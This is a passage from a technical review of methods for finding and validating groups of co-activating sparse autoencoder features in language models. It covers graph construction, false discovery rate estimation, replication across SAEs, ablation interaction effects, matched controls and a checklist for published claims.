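A LessWrong post, *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs*, gives the most detailed example of these methods on a large dictionary. The researcher ran the 131,072-feature Gemma Scope SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B on random passages of web text from FineWeb. On average, 133.7 features fired on each token, so the average feature fired on about 0.1% of tokens. The analysis had four stages.

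1. *Screening.* Compute the correlations between features, convert them with Fisher's transformation, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and keep each feature's strongest candidates.
2. *Regression.* Run the nodewise lasso on these candidates, trying several penalties for each feature, and keep a link only if both features' regressions select it.
3. *Repetition.* Repeat the search on 30 random samples. For each one, run a matching search after shuffling every feature separately.
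4. *Comparison.* Count how many of the 30 samples contain each link and compare the counts with those from the shuffled data.

The post gives the following counts.

| Samples containing the link | Links observed | Links expected from shuffled data | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
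| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Links that appear in only one sample are worthless as evidence, because the shuffled data contain more of them than the real data do, about 194,000 compared with 148,000. Requiring a second appearance removes 99% of the shuffled links but only 72% of the observed ones. The researcher had capped the FDR at 10%, so all 57,047 links that appeared at least twice passed.

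These figures are strong evidence that the features are not independent, but much weaker evidence of direct links, because the null removes indirect relations as well as direct ones. The lasso and the two-way rule have probably removed many indirect links, but the estimated FDR of 3.5% doesn't measure how many remain. Stability selection can't supply this measure either, because its bound requires a link to appear in more than half of the samples, far above the two of 30 in which some links appear.

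The shuffled links also fall on some pairs much more often than on others. If they were spread evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would appear in more than one sample, yet the table lists 1,981. The most likely reason is that features that fire often are more prone to chance links. If so, a single null for the whole graph may be too lenient for common features and too strict for rare ones. A separate null for each range of firing rates would fix this, but it would need more than the one shuffle per sample that the post used.

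The amount of data is another concern. The post lists 200 "activation samples per feature" without defining the term. If it means that an average feature fired 200 times, each sample had about 200,000 tokens, and two unrelated features would fire together 0.2 times on average. If it means 200 tokens in all, an average feature would never fire in about four fifths of the samples. On either reading, the search could detect only strong positive links and would miss links between features that exclude one another. On the first reading, the faulty p-values described earlier would also affect the screening stage, although the limit on candidates and the later stages would remove many of the resulting pairs.

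To see what the graph contained, the researcher looked only at the 302 links that appeared in all 30 samples. These connect 227 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary. One component has 98 features, and a handful of smaller ones have clear grammatical themes:

- possessive pronouns (nine features)
- forms of "to be" (nine features)
- "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb, as in "we prove that" (seven features)
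- "has been", alone or before particular words (five features)
- negations such as "not" and "didn't" (five features)

The researcher left out many tiny components, which mostly joined near-duplicates with similar dictionary directions. Community detection divided the large component into less tidy groups. One contained proper names and place names, and another mixed apostrophes, dates and legal citations. Two were catch-alls that included technical jargon and computer code.

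The small groups are plausible, but most centre on common words. A link between two features that both respond to "has been" could come entirely from the words, because the regressions do not hold token identity fixed. Requiring a link to appear in all 30 samples also favours features that fire often, which may explain why most groups are grammatical. The researcher describes the groups as mostly a "linguistic backbone". These groups provide little evidence about the other 56,745 links that passed the FDR limit. Grouping those links by connected components would work poorly, because about 2,000 chance links could join many unrelated groups.

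The researcher calls the work a proof of concept and acknowledges several limits. SAE activations are not normally distributed, so the graph is not a true precision matrix. After the initial screen, the method can only remove some of the remaining correlations. A link counts as stable if it recurs in samples from the same dataset, which does not show that the features are faithful to the model. Several settings also need more thorough testing.

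### The ICML study

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) applies a similar method to Gemma Scope SAEs. It combines the nodewise lasso with a null based on resampling, but chooses candidates by their *support*, the set of tokens on which a feature fires, rather than correlation. It builds graphs from FineWeb and the biology texts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

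A screen that keeps every pair of features that ever fire on the same token could in principle keep a pair whose correlation is zero. For rare features, the chance of this grows with the amount of data. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens have an 18% chance of firing together at least once in 200,000 tokens, and an 86% chance in two million. The screen is also poorly suited to finding exclusive groups, because features that never fire together would fail it regardless of the amount of data.

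The paper describes its graphs as sparse, modular and stable under resampling, with many links between features of related meaning. It reports that neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the features' dictionary directions explains the graphs well. The post also found only a weak relation between link strength and the similarity of directions. The mismatch with raw correlations suggests that the conditional step adds information. That information may not be correct, since errors in the lasso or the screen would also make the graphs differ from the correlations.

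Using two datasets is better than resampling from one. Some of the structure appears in both, and some in only one. A link that appears in only one dataset may reflect its mix of topics, but it could also be a real relation between features that seldom fire elsewhere. Links that appear in both are better candidates, but links that reflect common grammar would also recur, because almost any English text contains it. Testing links from the first dataset with conditional resampling on the second would show whether they remain when the other features are held fixed.

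## Testing whether a group is real in the network

A group that beats a suitable null is a real pattern in the activations, but it may come from the text or from one particular SAE, and the network may not use it. The table lists tests that can help rule out these possibilities, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What could still explain the group |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out texts | Overfitting | A shared cause, such as topic |
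| Replication on another corpus | One corpus's mix of topics | Grammar and common phrases |
| Replication with another SAE | Accidents of one training run | Regularities in the text |
| Comparison with random networks and token counts | Patterns that the text produces without training | A by-product of training that the network does not use |
| Ablation or amplification | A group with no effect on the output | A general effect of large edits |
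| Ablation or amplification with matched controls | A general effect of large edits | Another group that would do equally well |

### Held-out prediction

The analyst finds the groups on one set of texts, then predicts each member's activity from the other members on new texts. The right baseline is a group of the same size chosen by marginal dependence, because almost any related units predict a member's activity better than its firing rate alone does.

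Suppose units A and B each correlate with a target at 0.6 and with each other at 0.95, while unit C correlates with the target at 0.4 and is uncorrelated with A and B. If the analyst can use only two predictors, ranking by correlation selects A and B, which together explain 37% of the target's variance. A conditional method should select A and C, which together explain 52%. If a conditional method's selections don't also explain more variance than correlation ranking's on real data, the extra computation has little benefit.

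Accuracy is a poor score for on/off features because always predicting "off" is 99% accurate for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens. A better score is the average uncertainty left about the feature's state once the predictors are known, measured in bits per token. Without predictors, this feature's uncertainty is 0.081 bits, so a group that lowers this to 0.060 bits removes about a quarter of it.

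Held-out texts have topics too, so a group that exists only because of topic will still predict well on them. The reweighting check on brain recordings showed that a model can also predict well while missing the interactions that produced the data.

### Replication across corpora, seeds and widths

Replicating a group on a second corpus is simple because the SAE and its features stay the same. A second SAE has different features, so the analyst must first match them to the original ones.

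The usual method compares decoder directions, the directions that features add to the layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. Smaller models and smaller SAEs tended to share more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller set in almost none.

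At these rates, we shouldn't expect a whole group to reappear. If ten features each had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all ten would do so only 6% of the time. Partial overlap can still be convincing evidence. The probability that two random groups of ten from a dictionary of 16,384 share three or more features is about 0.00000002. Even if two runs each produced 800 groups, we would expect only 0.013 such overlaps by chance among all 640,000 pairings. Common features join groups more often than rare ones, so a better baseline shuffles group membership among features with similar firing rates.

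Matching by direction can mislead, because two features can add the same direction on different tokens. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore counts features as shared only if their encoder directions, which help determine when they fire, also match. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what two features add to the layer, token by token. The error is the squared distance between their contributions divided by the squared size of the first, which for decoder directions of length 1 equals

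1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.56, well above Li's limit of 0.25, although both cosines look high.

This measure extends naturally to groups:

1. Run both SAEs on the same new texts.
2. On each token, add up the contributions of a group's members. The sum is a vector in the layer's own space, so it does not depend on how an SAE divided that vector among features.
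3. For each pair of groups, one from each SAE, compute the squared distance between their sums, divided by the squared size of the first.
4. Pair the groups with the lowest errors, and compare these errors with those for shuffled groups.

The same steps work for two dictionary widths, where one feature in the narrow SAE may correspond to several in the wide one. A low error shows that both SAEs contain a group that contributes the same thing to the layer. It doesn't show that the links inside the group are the same, so the analyst should compare the links separately for members with a clear match.

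When the groups come from different layers, their vectors can't be compared directly. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) describe each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, and measure how far one feature's contexts must move to coincide with another's. They prove that the closest match is correct if the runner-up is farther away by more than twice the largest error in the estimated distances. The gap is rarely that large when the candidates are near-duplicates.

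Gerasimov and colleagues also found that features that rarely reappear span much the same subspace in every SAE. This supports comparing sets of features instead of single ones. But the subspace's effective dimension was around 60% of the layer's, which is far too large to confirm a group of ten features.

Li also tested whether matched features have the same function in the network. The test uses *ablation*, which sets a unit to zero or to a reference value and measures the change in the network's output. Li ablated a feature and, separately, its match from another SAE, and counted the pair as a success if the second change nearly reproduced the first. In three settings with two image models, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs succeeded. None succeeded when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. So a match can be informative about function, but it doesn't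 guarantee that the two features behave the same way.

### Separating the network from the text

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may agree because the text has a structure that any network would pass on. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much structure remains without training by fitting SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and they scored the label by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores fell to near chance only when they replaced every token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with new random noise each time the token occurred.

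The features did differ in complexity. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features of the trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Later layers are therefore a better place to look for groups that reflect learned computation.

To apply this comparison to groups, the analyst randomises the network's weights, trains a new SAE with the same settings and repeats the entire search. The score might be the number of groups that replicate or their average gain in held-out prediction. The analyst then computes a p-value as in conditional resampling, with random networks in place of resampled records.

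*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such tests. The title refers to a study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper points out that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. Training 20 extra SAEs is still a lot of work. The paper also suggests cheaper comparisons, each of which tests something different:

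- Reinitialising one block shows whether the group depends on what that block learned.
- A partly trained checkpoint shows when during training the group appeared.
- A random rotation of a layer's activations keeps all the information but mixes the neurons. If groups of the new, mixed units are just as strong, the original neurons had no special role.

If a group also appears in random networks, its existence is not evidence of learning. The group could still be useful, because a trained network might well use a pattern that comes from the text.

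In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model's trained weights but fixed parts of the SAE at random values or constrained them to stay close to random values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 compared with 0.90) and slightly better on a test of causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). Good scores on these measures therefore can't establish that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

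Token counts provide a check that takes less compute. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that many SAE features respond to particular tokens or short sequences, so the shared-word problem described earlier is probably common. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of tokens, and two features each fire on half of its occurrences and nowhere else. If they fire independently given the word, they will fire together on 0.025% of tokens, which is a thousand times the rate expected from their individual firing rates alone. If they actually fire together on 0.045% of tokens, that is 1.8 times the rate expected from the shared word, so something else must explain the excess.

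The analyst can do this for every pair by estimating each feature's firing rate for each token, multiplying the two rates and averaging the product over the text. Short sequences can replace single tokens if the corpus is large enough. For links between features that respond to different words, the analyst can adapt a method from another paper. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) regresses a measured effect on the logarithm of how often the relevant words occur in the same 512-token passage. Regressing link strength on the same quantity would show how much of the variation in strength is explained by word co-occurrence.

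### The interaction effect

All the tests so far, apart from Li's, use observation alone. To find out whether the network uses two units jointly, a researcher can ablate each one separately and then both together. Let Δ be the resulting drop in some measure of performance. The *interaction effect* is

I(A, B) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose a model's *logit* for the right answer, the score it later converts to a probability, is 3.0 higher than its logit for the main wrong answer. Ablating A lowers this margin to 2.8, ablating B lowers it to 2.7, and ablating both lowers it to 1.5. The drops are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, so the interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0. Two thirds of the joint effect appears only when both units are ablated.

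The next table shows the interaction for three simple mechanisms. In each one, the output falls from 1 to 0 when both units are missing.

| Mechanism | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The output needs both units | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, calls a positive interaction "coupling" and a negative one "redundancy". These names can mislead, as the table shows. Units that can replace each other are redundant in the everyday sense, yet their interaction is positive. Units that the output needs together have a negative interaction. So do two steps in a chain, because breaking the chain a second time does no further damage. It is safer to report all three drops and describe the mechanism they suggest.

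Some papers divide the interaction by the expected effect, Δ(A) + Δ(B), which can exaggerate small results. The largest ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* was 0.68, but the interaction was only 0.122 and the expected effect 0.180. The only interaction the paper describes as clear was −1.806, and its ratio was only −0.24.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with group size, and ten units have 1,023 combinations to ablate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of ablating a unit when the rest of the group is already ablated, minus its effect in the intact network, equals the sum of all the interactions that involve that unit and other members. Computing this difference for all ten units takes only 21 ablations: each unit alone, each set of nine, and all ten together. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a sum of zero does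 not prove that there are no interactions.

### Why interactions are hard to interpret

The first difficulty is that the measured interaction depends on the scale. Suppose ablating either A or B alone lowers the log odds of the right answer by 3, and ablating both lowers them by 6. The effects add, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. But there is one on the probability scale. If the log odds start at 4, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.73 with either ablation and to 0.12 with both, so the joint drop is 0.36 larger than the sum of the separate drops. If the log odds start at 0, the joint drop is 0.41 smaller than the sum.

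Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far the output distribution has moved, has a similar problem. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in logits. If two ablations change the logits identically and each causes a divergence of 0.01, ablating both causes about 0.04, so the interaction is +0.02 even though the effects on the logits add. Gong and colleagues' theory avoids this by computing interactions on the logits, though later layers can still respond nonlinearly.

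Redundancy can also make important units look unimportant. Gong and colleagues studied a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads in GPT-2 on the same task and found three that had almost no effect alone but contributed to effects in pairs. A weak effect from ablating one member is therefore not a good reason to remove it from a group.

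In other networks, the joint effect of ablating features is smaller than the sum of their single effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this for all 20 tested pairs of SAE features from the same biological pathways, with a median ratio of joint to summed effects of 0.74. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but a chain of features or a saturated output could produce the same pattern. It also reports ablating eight sets of three features in all seven combinations, which is the right design for finding three-way interactions.

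Ablation can also push the network into states that it never reaches in normal use. If two features always fire together, removing one gives later layers a combination they have never received, and the damage may be due to this novelty. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input, is usually less disruptive than setting it to zero, but it can still break relations with other units. Normalisation layers also complicate ablation, because they rescale everything that remains. Gong and colleagues found that holding the normalisation fixed made the backup heads easier to identify.

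The interaction effect is nearly useless for groups of mutually exclusive features, because when only one member fires on a token, ablating the whole group there is the same as ablating that member. A better test is to substitute one member for another. If features for Monday and Tuesday belong to one group, switching off the first and switching on the second should change the model's answers from ones that fit Monday to ones that fit Tuesday.

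Statistical dependence doesn't imply an interaction either. Two features that nearly always fire together can still have effects that just add. The direct test of whether one unit drives another in a later layer is to change the first and measure the second, without looking at the output. Units in the same layer can't pass this test on the same token, because neither acts on the other within a layer.

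### Matched control groups

Large edits damage a network wherever they are made, so a group's effect means little without a control. A basic control is a random set with the same number of units. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) added noise to the quarter of attention heads that ranked highest on a measure of synergy relative to redundancy. This reduced performance more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones. But the chosen heads may also lie in more sensitive layers or have larger activations, and matching only the number of heads does not control for either.

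The control units should therefore come from the same layers and have similar firing rates and activation norms. For a coordinated group, the analyst should also match the size of the total edit on each token, because the group's members fire together. Suppose ten features have directions at right angles and each fires with strength 1. When all ten fire, ablating them removes a vector of length √10, or about 3.2. Ten unrelated features with the same firing rates would seldom fire together, so ablating them usually removes a vector of length 1 or nothing. The analyst can match the edits, for example, by rescaling the control's edit or by choosing a control group whose members also fire together.

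*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows the value of a well-matched control. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and ranked the other heads by how much their effects grew. This ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they then chose the 16 that best matched the original three in the damage their removal caused, the size of the change in output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed rather than on how much damage the removal did.

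Control edits that are poorly matched to the real ones can mislead in either direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a direction that supposedly carried a particular cue in a language model. Edits of about the same size along a direction computed from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. In another comparison, the control edits had almost no effect, but they were less than half as large as the real ones, so the difference was weak evidence that the real direction mattered.

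A negative result needs a *positive control*, an edit that ought to work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected SAE features that often fired just before a particular token, and tested on separate text whether ablating each one mainly harmed the prediction of that token. This held for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar firing rates and activation sizes. As positive controls, the researchers ablated directions they expected to affect each token. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller of two models, so failing the test there is evidence against a feature. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is only weak evidence.

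### What co-activation groups can do

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, published at the ACL conference in 2026, is the most thorough causal test of feature groups in this literature. It also shows how much a marginal method can achieve. The researchers found the groups using short prompts with three worked examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by a fourth for the model to complete. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token. They then linked and filtered these features as described earlier, using a correlation cut-off of 0.9.

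They then looked for groups that represented a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". When asked for the capital of China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which are capitals, but not China's. Without the capital-city group, "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, and "the" and "China" became slightly more likely.

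The researchers next ablated the group for one concept or relation and amplified the group for another. For example, they asked about China while replacing the China group with the Nigeria group. They counted a trial as a success if the model gave the answer that would be correct for the substituted concept or relation. These tests used a different prompt format from the one used to find the groups.

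| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both together | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The last row tests composition. When the model was asked for the capital of China, replacing China with Nigeria and "capital" with "language" could make it answer "English". For country facts, changing both parts worked almost as often as changing one alone. Verb transformations were much less successful, and changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked.

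The edits were mostly specific. After the researchers ablated country-fact groups, the model still correctly answered all questions about other country facts and verbs, and 93% of translation questions. Ablating verb groups, however, reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks.

This is strong evidence that many of the groups affect the model in the expected way. A large random edit might stop the model from answering "Beijing", but it would hardly ever produce the capital of a chosen country. The evidence that the features work as a coordinated group is weaker, for three reasons:

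- *The comparison with single features is uneven.* Editing only the most influential feature for each concept or relation in the country task gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75%. The groups did better, but they also changed more features across more layers. A fairer baseline would edit equally many features that the researchers had chosen one at a time.
- *Many members may be copies.* In a short prompt, features that fire only on the word "China" have correlations near 1 and, like the "-self" features in GPT-2, may represent one concept repeated across layers.
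- *The researchers selected the groups by hand.* For country facts, they chose groups partly by what happened when they ablated them, and they tuned the strength of the amplification. The percentages therefore describe selected groups, not a typical output of the search. The tasks were also small, with 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs.

Groups found by plain co-activation can already pass demanding causal tests, so passing such tests does not show that conditioning helped. A fair comparison would give both methods the same prompts, number of features and size of edit. Conditioning would be an improvement if it achieved the same change with fewer side effects, found members that co-activation misses, or better predicted which units interact. The most informative features to test are those that only one method selects. If ablating the features that only co-activation selected has no effect,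 conditioning correctly excluded them.

### Labels and blind tests

Researchers often support a group by showing that its members have related labels. This is weak evidence, because the results for random networks and partly random SAEs show that readable labels can appear without learned computation. Labels can also be wrong. In the ACL study, none of the groups for Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain, although some of these groups worked as expected. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland.

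A readable label may not carry over to a similar SAE. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, describes a matched pair of features with one labeled as mathematical markup and the other as the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. Both labels are clear, but a language model rated their similarity at 2 out of 10.

With groups, there is a further problem. A person who knows that ten features belong together will look for a theme, and features from the same kind of text usually offer one. A blind test can measure how much of the theme comes from the labeller:

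1. For each real group, make a decoy by replacing every member with a feature from the same layer that has a similar firing rate and fires in texts on similar topics.
2. Mix the real groups and decoys, and hide which is which.
3. Show a labeller the texts that most activate half of a group's members, and ask for one label.
4. Give the label to a judge who has not seen those texts. The judge must pick a remaining member of the group from five candidates with similar firing rates and topics.
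5. Compare the judge's success on real groups and decoys.

Judges who guessed would be right 20% of the time. If judges were right for 14 of 20 real groups and 5 of 20 decoys, a gap this large in favour of the real groups would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The labels would then describe something the members share, but testing whether the network uses it would still require interventions.

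### A checklist for published claims

All of these points matter for a paper that claims a network uses a group, but a paper that only describes patterns in activations does not need interventions.

1. *Conditioning.* Which variables did the researchers hold fixed, and could any of them be a common effect of the units?
2. *Separate data.* Did they choose the groups, penalties and labels on different texts from those they used for testing?
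3. *Sample size.* How many independent samples did they have, and for negative links, how many joint firings would chance have produced?
4. *Marginal baseline.* Would the same number of units, chosen by correlation or co-firing, do as well?
5. *Replication.* Does the group reappear in another corpus and another SAE, and how much overlap would chance produce?
6. *Text.* How much of the group appears in random networks or follows from token counts?
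7. *Controls.* Did the control edits match the real ones in layer and in size on each token?
8. *Interactions.* Does the paper report the single and joint effects, and does the interaction survive a change of scale?
9. *Sensitivity.* If a test found nothing, did a positive control show that it could have found something?
10. *Selection.* How many groups did the search return, and what happened to those that the paper does not discuss?
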